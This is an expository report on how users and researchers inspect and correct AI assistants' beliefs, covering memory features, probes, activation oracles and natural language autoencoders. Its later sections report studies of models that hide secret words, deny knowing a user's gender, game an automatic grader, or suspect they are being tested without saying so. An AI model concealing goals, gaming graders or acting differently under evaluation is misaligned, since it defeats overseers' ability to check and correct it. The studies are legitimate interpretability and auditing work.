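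Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Average comfort was 1.74 for the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. Fifteen participants wondered how the system could have known. Links to the original messages show how, and participants used them to decide whether to correct an inference or only restrict its use. Restriction mattered to them because their comfort depended heavily on who received the inference. Comfort averaged 3.75 when ChatGPT's own provider used an inference to improve conversations, but 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf.

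There were few participants, and they were unusually familiar with AI. They are also better judges of whether they applied for a job than of whether they "persevere under strain", a description many people would accept. The inferences came from the researchers' own tool, so they show what a language model could conclude from someone's chats, but ChatGPT may have concluded something else.

### ChatGPT's memory summary

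When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024, it was a list of separate entries, which often went out of date. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in 2026 it released an improved version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. This process combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the new version raised factual recall in OpenAI's tests from 67.9% to 82.8%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%.

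Users can inspect the result in two places. The memory summary is a page of text about the user. The user can highlight a passage and correct it, or type a correction into a box. A "Sources" list may also appear below an answer, showing the past chats, saved memories, files or connected emails that contributed to it.

Neither the summary nor the sources are complete. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the summary as a "high-level view" that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Sources likewise "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Reading the summary can reveal a false belief, but a user who finds none can't conclude that ChatGPT holds no false beliefs about her.

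The old list was crude, but users could read and delete each entry separately. The new memory works better, but it has a real drawback, which is that users read a summary of it rather than the memory itself. Users can switch back to the old list where that option is available.

The controls also differ in what they remove. OpenAI promises that "Don't mention this again" will reduce how often ChatGPT refers to something, but the original chat, file or email stays in place. The promise doesn't make clear whether the information can still influence an answer that doesn't mention it.

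To remove a saved memory fully from ChatGPT, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat in which she first shared the information, because deleting one leaves the other. She must also remove the information from the summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and if she turns it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from them. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

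According to Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?*, Claude instead saves separate topics during a conversation, and each project has its own memory. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that since August 2026 users have been able to see everything Claude remembers "topic by topic" and edit or delete any of it. Claude leaves subjects such as health, religion and politics out of memory unless the user allows them. Storing memories as separate topics is closer to ChatGPT's old list and makes a particular belief easier to find. But Claude can also search past chats, so here too the information may exist outside the entry that the user edits.

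Many people don't know that there are stored memories to look for. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed that it lasts for only one conversation. Others thought that their chats go straight into the model's training data, and many said they didn't know how it works. Someone who believes that memory ends with the conversation has no reason to open a memory page, however good it is.

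### Correcting a mail sorter

The most detailed study of correction concerns a much simpler system. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built and tested EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, in this case hockey and baseball. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes its approach as the first to use explanations explicitly for this kind of interactive teaching.

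EluciDebug uses a method called naive Bayes. For each folder, it starts with the proportion of known messages in that folder and multiplies by a probability for each word in the new message. To calculate a word's probability, it adds 1 to the number of times each tracked word occurs in the folder, then divides that word's new count by the total of all the new counts. The added 1 is an imaginary occurrence, like the imaginary refusal in the calendar estimate. Without it, a single word that had never appeared in a folder would rule that folder out.

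Suppose the system tracks ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each folder. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs four times under hockey and never under baseball. Its probability is (4 + 1)/(40 + 10), or 0.10, for hockey and (0 + 1)/(40 + 10), or 0.02, for baseball, a ratio of five to one. If the folders are the same size and the message contains no other tracked word, the system calculates an 83% probability that the message is about hockey. With twice as many hockey messages as baseball messages, the probability would be 91%.

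EluciDebug shows the user nearly all of this. For each message, it displays the words that mattered, coloured by topic and larger if they had more influence. Below them, a chart compares the folder sizes, and a final line gives the resulting certainty. A separate panel lists every word the system tracks, with one bar for each topic.

Those bars are also the controls. Dragging hockey's bar for "Stanley" upwards increases the number of imaginary occurrences. Raising it from 1 to 6 changes the word's probability for hockey to 10/55, or 0.18, and the certainty to 90%. The user can also add or remove words and undo any change to the list. Small arrows show which predictions became more or less certain, and a grey background marks those that switched folders.

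As the user files more messages, real occurrences accumulate and the six imaginary ones would gradually stop mattering, so EluciDebug rescales them to preserve the weight she chose. A calendar assistant would need a similar policy. If its user says that mornings are fine, it could add ten imaginary acceptances, which would lower the estimate from 0.71 to 10/24, or 0.42. Someone has to choose that number by deciding how much her statement should count against her past behaviour, and also decide what happens if she keeps declining. Kulesza and colleagues hold that a system should always honour feedback, and cite a study of learning thermostats whose owners stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect. CALO's users had a similar complaint.

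The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version with no explanations, in which they could only tell the system which folder a message belonged in. Both versions started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The experiment scored the predictions using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system puts messages in the wrong folder or leaves them out of the right one.

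| | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 using the words tracked during the task | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 using all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

EluciDebug's users got higher F1 scores during the task, probably in part because their classifiers could use more words. They added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, while the comparison version could track only ten. When the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the messages that participants had labelled, the people without explanations got higher scores because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. They never did better for the same number of actions, though. Editing the system's reasons seems to work better when examples are scarce or the user has little time, and labelling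 when she can label many examples quickly.

The 52% higher score for understanding also needs qualifying, because participants who had used EluciDebug had a copy of its word list during the test. The test was to explain why a similar system would sort certain messages as it did. Most of the EluciDebug group's advantage came from spotting words with no obvious link to the topic, which such a list would help with. The group had also seen an explanation of folder size throughout the task, but scored only 1.8 out of 8 on it, against 0.6 for the others.

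### Correction as a test

When someone edits a word in EluciDebug, the predictions change because the bar on the screen and the sorting method use the same number. In an assistant built on a language model, the statement the user reads and the process that produces the behaviour may be separate. Correcting the statement can help show whether they are connected. If the assistant declined the 9:30 meeting because of a stored belief about mornings, removing that belief should change how it responds to a similar invitation. If the response stays the same, the belief may not have been the reason it declined.

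She could run this as a small experiment, provided that the assistant has a preview mode in which it sends nothing:

1. Give it a 9:30 invitation several times and note how often it would decline, since a language model may not respond the same way every time.
2. Delete the belief about mornings, change nothing else, and repeat.
3. Try an invitation that the belief shouldn't affect, such as one for four o'clock, to see whether the deletion disrupted something else.
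4. Restore the belief and check that the refusals return.

A plausible but false reason, such as the one about quiet work hours, should fail this test.

Deleting the belief is a better way than contradicting it to test whether it caused the refusals. If she writes "mornings are fine", the assistant may accept the next invitation because she has given it a new instruction, even if it declined on Tuesday because of the colleague. If she deletes a note that played no part, the refusals should continue.

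The most serious objection is that the assistant may hold copies of the belief elsewhere. Suppose it has a note about mornings and can also read two months of old invitations. The note may well have caused the refusal, but once it is gone, the assistant can reach the same conclusion from the invitations. The user may then wrongly conclude from the test that the explanation was false. OpenAI's list of places to clear before information is gone shows how likely this is in practice. The behaviour can also change at first, only for a background process to find the old evidence some weeks later and restore the belief. A user would have to repeat the test to notice.

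A correction can also change a belief that the assistant uses without visibly changing its behaviour. If the assistant declines whenever its estimate exceeds 0.6, for example, it will still decline after a correction lowers the estimate from 0.71 to 0.63. EluciDebug's arrows show even changes too small to alter a prediction, but most assistants show only what they did.

Some edits change only what the system says. A chatbot told "Don't mention this again" may stop mentioning a subject but still use the information, so the user needs to look at what it recommends or does.

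Even a clear result shows only how the assistant behaves now, so it is evidence that the note caused Tuesday's refusal, but not proof. The procedure also requires an entry that she can find and delete, so she can't use it on a belief that exists only in the network's weights or activations.

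## Beliefs held only in a network's internal numbers

If the calendar user deletes the note about mornings and all the old invitations, and the assistant still declines 9:30 meetings, the belief may exist only as a pattern in the network's activations that appears whenever an early invitation arrives. In that case she has no entry to open, but researchers can read the pattern in two main ways. They can build a simple detector for one property they chose in advance, or train a second language model to describe the activation in words.

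### Information that a network carries but doesn't use

A network's activations can contain information that doesn't affect what the system does. When an assistant's network processes an invitation, for example, its activations probably show whether the sender typed in capitals. Someone could build an accurate detector for capitals without learning whether they affect the reply. A pattern that has no effect on later parts of the network is not a belief.

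The usual detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total *t* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(–*t*)). For example, if the activation is 2, –1 and 0.5, and a probe for "this user avoids mornings" has weights 1, 0.4 and –0.6, the total is 2 – 0.4 – 0.3 = 1.3, which gives a probability of 0.79. Real activations have thousands of numbers. To find the weights, researchers collect activations from cases where they know the answer and adjust the weights until the probe gets most of them right.

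To test whether the network uses the pattern, researchers change the activation and let the network continue. Subtracting twice the probe's weights from the example activation gives 0, –1.8 and 1.7, which lowers the probe's output to 0.15. The subtraction guarantees that drop, so the evidence comes from what the assistant does next, as it does when the user deletes a note. If the assistant now accepts the 9:30 meeting, the pattern probably helped to cause the refusals. If it still declines, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use for this decision, although here too there may be another copy elsewhere.

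A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained language models to keep a secret word. Probes could identify the word from a model's activations, even when the conversation was unrelated to it. Bersia and Gaintseva interpret this as a lasting trace of the training, not as a sign that the model was using the word to answer an unrelated question.

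### A dashboard for a chatbot's guesses

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) let ordinary users read and change a chatbot's internal guesses about them. They chose LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose activations anyone can inspect, and looked for its guesses about users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no real conversations labelled with this information, so they used language models to simulate users with different attributes, producing 13,900 artificial conversations.

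They trained two sets of probes. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at its final word. The added sentence prompts the model to work out the attribute, so a reading probe for age can be accurate even if the model would never have considered age when answering the user's question. The "control" probes used the activation at the end of the user's own message, just before the model starts its reply.

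For the causal test, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question by pushing the activations towards opposite values, such as female and male. They then asked another model, GPT-4, to identify which answer was which, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

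| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Answers changed as intended, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Answers changed as intended, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at detecting each attribute but better at changing the answers, so the most accurate detector doesn't necessarily find the pattern that most affects behaviour. The results show that these patterns can affect the model's answers, but not how much they do so in a normal conversation, because the researchers altered them strongly, in ten layers at once and throughout the reply.

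Some effects were troubling because changing the chatbot's belief about the user could change the facts it gave. Asked about travel to Hawaii, it first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its belief about the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

The dashboard, TalkTuner, is a panel beside the chat. Each attribute starts as "unknown" and then shows the model's top guess with a percentage. The user can open a list of alternatives. They can also click an arrow to fix an attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

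Nineteen people used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They did one task with the chat alone, one with the readings, and one with the readings and the controls. After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched what people said about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Chen and colleagues didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so the accuracy of those readings with real users is unknown.

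A dashboard reading can be wrong about the user but still accurately show what the model believes. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The suggestions were evidence that the model did hold this false belief. The researchers saw this kind of match between the chatbot's behaviour and the dashboard several times. The distinction matters because users should correct a false belief in the model, but if the probe has misread the model, a "correction" could introduce a problem.

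Participants mostly liked the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, their wish to see the readings averaged 6.11 and their wish to use the controls averaged 6.00. But five found it uncomfortable to watch a chatbot infer their demographics, and seven worried about privacy. One participant pointed out that correcting a reading can also be unpleasant, because a poor user would have to mark her own status as "low".

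Nearly half the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers, which they could not have done by asking the chatbot whether it was biased. One man's ten-day itinerary for the Maldives shrank to eight days when he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Three people got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers that way and said it made her sad that the better settings didn't match who she was.

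The participants were a narrow group, since 16 of the 19 were students or researchers and nine had doctorates. The dashboard also covers only the four attributes its designers chose, so it would show nothing about mornings unless somebody had trained a probe for them.

### Putting questions to an activation

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, so researchers don't need a separate probe for each property. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built verbalizers, called oracles, that answer questions. An oracle is a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert activations at marked places in its input and add a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. The examples cover hidden instructions the model had received,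 yes-or-no questions about a text, and the words just before or after the activation.

The most interesting tests involved information that appeared nowhere in the text. In one, models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting a model's internals. In another, models answered as though the user were of a particular gender but denied knowing it when asked. A user would want evidence beyond the assistant's own account in a case like this, and the oracles again beat the earlier internal methods.

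However, Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and will usually answer even when their confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest the answer. If the calendar user asks an oracle whether the assistant thinks she avoids mornings, it will probably answer "yes" whatever the activation contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question could change their scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up a rationale about memorable brand names.

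Learning adds another difficulty. One would expect an oracle to get better at explaining a model if it trains on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found the reverse. They tested oracles on models that had learned to give clues to a secret word:

| What the oracle trained on | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, before it learned any secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
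| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them but didn't appear in their answers. Perhaps an oracle learns to ignore a word that is always present because it doesn't help distinguish one training example from another. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller.

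If the same thing happens in an assistant that keeps learning, retraining its verbalizer after every update might hide the beliefs that have become permanent. A verbalizer from before the updates could be the better choice. However, Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one small model and a few secret words.

### From numbers to words and back

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs neither a question nor a set of known answers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is an activation and the code is a few short paragraphs of English. One model, the verbalizer, writes the paragraphs, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from them alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor is cut off at the layer the activation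 came from.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points. For each one, it writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the break.
3. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's description from the matching activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.
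4. The two then train together on activations without Claude's descriptions. The verbalizer writes its own, and the reconstructor turns them back into numbers. The reconstructor learns by regression, which means adjusting its weights to shrink the error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer.

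Without steps 2 and 3, the verbalizer starts out writing nonsense. In some early runs that skipped them, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. During step 4, a penalty also keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it learned in step 3.

Call the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. Training tries to minimise the average of ‖*h* – *ĥ*‖², which is the difference between each pair of numbers, squared and added up. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

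fraction of variance explained = 1 – (average of ‖*h* – *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* – *h̄*‖²)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.40 and the reconstructions give 0.12, the fraction is 1 − 0.12/0.40, or 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that does no better than the average scores 0. Claude's descriptions usually get the pair to a score between 0.3 and 0.4, and training the two together raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula compares only the original and reconstructed numbers, so it doesn't measure whether the text between them is true.

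### What researchers found with autoencoders

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. In one such conversation, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. Claude seemed to have wrongly concluded that the user's first language was Russian, a belief that no memory page would have shown the user. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

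The researchers can also edit a description to test whether its content affects what Claude writes. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit and carrots. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's real activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

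Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score well with the automatic grader used in training. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor then had to work out the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data that had instilled it. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the motive.

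Anthropic has also used autoencoders to look for cases in which Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was below 1%.

These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They took 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of Claude's transcripts and generated a description for each token. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the whole transcript. Sampling 200 tokens would probably have given higher figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is in a test. The method also misses some suspicion. In a test of whether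 Claude would resort to blackmail, it detected suspicion less often than Claude stated it openly.

Nobody can look up whether Claude believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a lab. Signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11. Pushing Claude's activations towards or away from "this is a test" raised or lowered those signs, as expected.

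Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They point out that this state could, for example, represent artificial-sounding prompts rather than a belief about being tested, and would respond to all these changes in the same way. The same problem arises with the calendar assistant, where representations of "this meeting is early" and "she dislikes early meetings" would both become active at 9:30 and fade by the afternoon, but only the second is a belief about the user.

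### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

Even if the reconstructor can recover an activation from a text, the text may not accurately describe what the activation contains. The researchers found that their descriptions often make false claims about what the model has just read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes are right more often than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. On average, removing a true claim worsens the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect is too noisy to use for checking any single claim. Although reconstructions improved over training, the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

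Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites a replication that tested the inference more directly. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what Claude wrote in step 2. Claude's instructions were now to make false statements about each snippet. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After the full training, this autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for one that had started from ordinary descriptions. Yet a language model acting as judge rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. ("Implausible" here means false about the text. It doesn't mean unconvincing, as it would in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.)

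The ordinary autoencoder also did poorly. The share of its claims that the judge accepted fell from 21% to 7.6% while the verbalizer and reconstructor trained together. Training did remove useless material. When Claude ended every description by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. But a false statement can survive if it helps the reconstructor or if there is nothing better to replace it.

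False text can work this well partly because some of it is still true. Even when told to get everything wrong, Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, and that word seems to give the reconstructor much of the information it needs. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The errors may also have followed a pattern, which would let the reconstructor learn which kinds of mistake went with which kinds of text.

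The replication covered only one small and rather dated model, with 20,000 training documents where Anthropic's researchers had used 100,000 for the same model. The judge could check claims only against the text, because nobody had a record of the model's processing. Larger autoencoders are also more truthful. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were right, and 24% of claims about details. The 99.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Anthropic's own descriptions are false. It does show that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The comparison with Opus 4.6 supports this, because that autoencoder was more truthful but had a lower score, 0.61.

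Šekrst and Geld offer a general reason for this: a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Suppose a description says that a pattern appears at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only as far as it changed the reconstruction, whichever claim was true. For the calendar assistant, a description might read "invitation for 9:30 on Thursday; protecting her quiet work hours". The time and day would help identify the activation, but the user already knows them and wants to know whether the part about quiet hours is true.

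In the rabbit experiment, editing the description changed the rhyme, and Šekrst and Geld agree that this shows a causal connection. But the evidence came from altering the activation and watching what Claude wrote, not from the reconstruction score, so it doesn't answer the objection. This seems right, and it fits the advice of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to use descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld worry that confirmation is hardest where people most want to use the tool, such as when a model may be hiding a goal and there is no independent record of that goal.

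Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. For example, a verbalizer could always write "evening" for "morning" and "morning" for "evening", and the reconstructor could learn to swap them back. The reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, but human readers would get the time of day wrong. In practice, such codes don't seem to be the main problem. Paraphrasing Anthropic's descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two autoencoders, but both had trouble distinguishing true accounts from false ones.

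That trouble showed up in a ranking task. For each of about 95 conversations per model, Denamganaï prepared a true account and several fluent false ones that changed one or two claims. A language model then ranked the accounts using either the autoencoder's descriptions or the conversation itself. Its score was scaled so that 0% matched its performance with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% was a perfect ranking. Using the descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for another small model, Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% using the conversation. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation had come from, and training rewards little more than that.

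Reading a transcript is always the best way to answer questions about its contents, so Denamganaï also tested a question that the transcript can't answer. The model saw a hint before it chose among several options, and the question was whether it chose as it did because of the hint. Running the model again without the hint gives the answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. The calendar user's "why did you decline?" is a very similar question.

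### What this offers an ordinary user

The autoencoders were built for researchers and have been tested by researchers. The auditors in Anthropic's experiments were AI agents that could question the model as often as they liked. The staff who investigated the Russian replies had the full text, descriptions for many tokens and access to the training data. Anthropic advises looking for themes rather than trusting single claims, and seeking independent confirmation. A calendar user who sees one well-written sentence about her assistant's "thoughts" cannot follow this advice or investigate as the auditors and staff did. Šekrst and Geld criticise Anthropic's announcement for this reason. Its subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which lay readers are much more likely to see than the technical paper's cautions.

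The computation required is another obstacle. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 300-token invitation would take about 150,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which would rule out two months of email. An assistant could instead describe just a few activations, perhaps those just before it decides, but it would lose some of the repetition that helps separate true claims from false ones.

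Anthropic has used autoencoders to audit two of its models before release. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that should be useful immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitoring team can investigate a false alarm, but a user who is wrongly told that her assistant privately considers her unreliable has no way to check and may believe it.

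The chatbot dashboard is the only one of these methods that its researchers tested on people using a chatbot for everyday tasks. It showed a few attributes, the researchers had checked that each one affected the answers, and users could change a setting and see the result. A designer could use a verbalizer to find candidate beliefs for such a dashboard. If the verbalizer's descriptions kept mentioning mornings, the developers could train a probe for that belief, test whether changing it stopped the refusals, and only then show it to the user. They would have to do this for her because every step requires access to the activations, which the providers of most commercial assistants don't share.

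## Saying what the system is doing and why

A complete list of the assistant's beliefs wouldn't tell the calendar user which of them led to the refusal in her sent mail. For that she needs statements about its behaviour. Suppose that after declining the 9:30 meeting, the assistant starts looking for another time with her colleague. It could then tell her four things:

| Statement | Example | What would make it false |
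|---|---|---|
| Present activity | "I'm looking for a time on Thursday afternoon." | It has stopped looking |
| Reason | "I declined 9:30 because I believe you avoid morning meetings." | Something else caused the refusal |
| Next step | "I'll offer him two o'clock." | It offers another time, or none |
| Expected result | "He'll probably accept." | He rarely accepts such offers |

Any of these can be false while the others are true. She can check most of them by looking at her mail or waiting a day, but nothing in her inbox will show whether the reason is true.

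### A model from military robotics

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts this kind of information into three levels for soldiers who supervise robots and unmanned vehicles. Situation awareness means understanding what is happening around you well enough to anticipate what comes next. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including how likely it is to succeed.

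The assistant's current activity and next step belong to level 1, its reason to level 2, and the expected result to level 3. In a learning system, it helps to separate the activity from the next step, because the system can learn something between announcing a step and taking it. If the assistant announces that it will decline the next morning call and the user accepts one just after that, its estimate falls from 0.71 to 0.67. This is below a threshold of 0.7, so the assistant would no longer decline.

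Users don't have to go through the levels in order. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Before a refusal goes out, the calendar user may want only a preview such as "I'm about to decline, and he'll probably suggest next week", but afterwards she wants the reason.

A system can also give its reasons visually. In one design that Chen, Procci and colleagues describe, each vehicle on a map has an icon that is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach a target and more solid the better its equipment suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent chose a vehicle that wasn't the closest.

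More information also takes more effort to read. If an agent is unreliable, a good display should make people trust it less. In later simulation experiments, Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that operators performed better as agents became more transparent, and also saw transparent agents as more trustworthy. Under the model, that extra trust is desirable only if the agents deserved it.

The model sets out what to tell people, but not how to generate the explanations. A program can compute them from the system's plans and logs, a language model can write them as it works, or a separate process can compose them afterwards.

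### How CALO got from a question to an answer

CALO, the office assistant whose users wanted to know what it was doing and why, had a component that computed its explanations. McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, in *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, illustrate it with the purchase of a laptop. CALO has to get three quotes, have someone sign an approval form, and send the order to the purchasing department. If the user asks about the quotes, the component works as follows:

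1. The user picks a type of question, in this case "Why are you doing this?" Other types cover progress, history, future plans, timing and sources.
2. A dispatcher passes the question to the part of the system that can answer it. Questions about tasks go to an explainer for SPARK, the program that selects and carries out CALO's actions.
3. The explainer queries SPARK. What does it currently intend to do? Which procedure led to that intention? Which conditions did it meet before the procedure could start? The answers go into a database as a snapshot.
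4. Another program turns the snapshot into a formal proof that CALO is getting quotes. The proof has three supports: the task serves a goal the user already accepts (relevance), the conditions for starting it held at the time (applicability), and a condition for ending it is still unmet (termination).
5. The component selects the part of the proof that suits the question, the situation and the user's preferences, and puts it into words. The simplest answer would be "I am trying to buy a laptop, and getting quotes is one subgoal in the process."
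6. It suggests follow-up questions, such as why the task isn't finished yet or what sources CALO used.

Explaining termination was new, since earlier explanation programs mostly explained conclusions. A task keeps running, so a user may reasonably ask why the assistant hasn't finished. The answer might be that it has two quotes and needs three.

*A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) describes alternative strategies for answering each type of question. To answer a "why" question, the component could show the larger goal, the conditions that allowed the task to start, or the origin of the procedure.

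CALO's explanations have the same advantage as MYCIN's because they come from the procedures and conditions that SPARK uses to choose what to do. This leaves little room for a plausible but false account. They also have MYCIN's limitation, since they go no deeper than the procedures. If CALO had learned a bad purchasing procedure, the component could faithfully report that CALO was following it, and the user would still need to find out how CALO came to learn it. The component could report where a procedure came from, but McGuinness and colleagues left fuller handling of learned procedures to future work.

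### Beliefs, goals and preferences

SPARK is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) system, which means it stores beliefs about the world, goals ("desires"), and the plans it has committed to ("intentions"). Explanations in these terms should be easy to follow, because people explain each other's actions in the same way. Montese (2026) notes in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that when people think someone acted on purpose, they most often explain the action by the person's intentions.

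Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, add preferences, which they call "valuings". In their example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, needs coffee. The kitchen has a free machine that makes bad coffee and requires a staff card. His colleague Ann has a good machine in her office, and a shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. If Jo goes to the shop, a program playing his part would explain that it had money, that Ann was out, and that it prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. The first two reasons establish which options were open, and the preference explains why it chose the shop.

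People seem to want explanations that include preferences. In one study, 109 participants ranked five explanations of a coffee choice, and the two ranked highest both included a preference. In two of the three groups, preferences combined with beliefs ranked higher than preferences alone. In a second study, which used a software personal assistant, including a preference was again the best predictor of a high ranking. Explaining how one step prepared for another didn't help. The rankings show which explanations people like, so they are evidence of plausibility, but the explanations are also faithful as long as the system really chooses by its stored beliefs and preferences.

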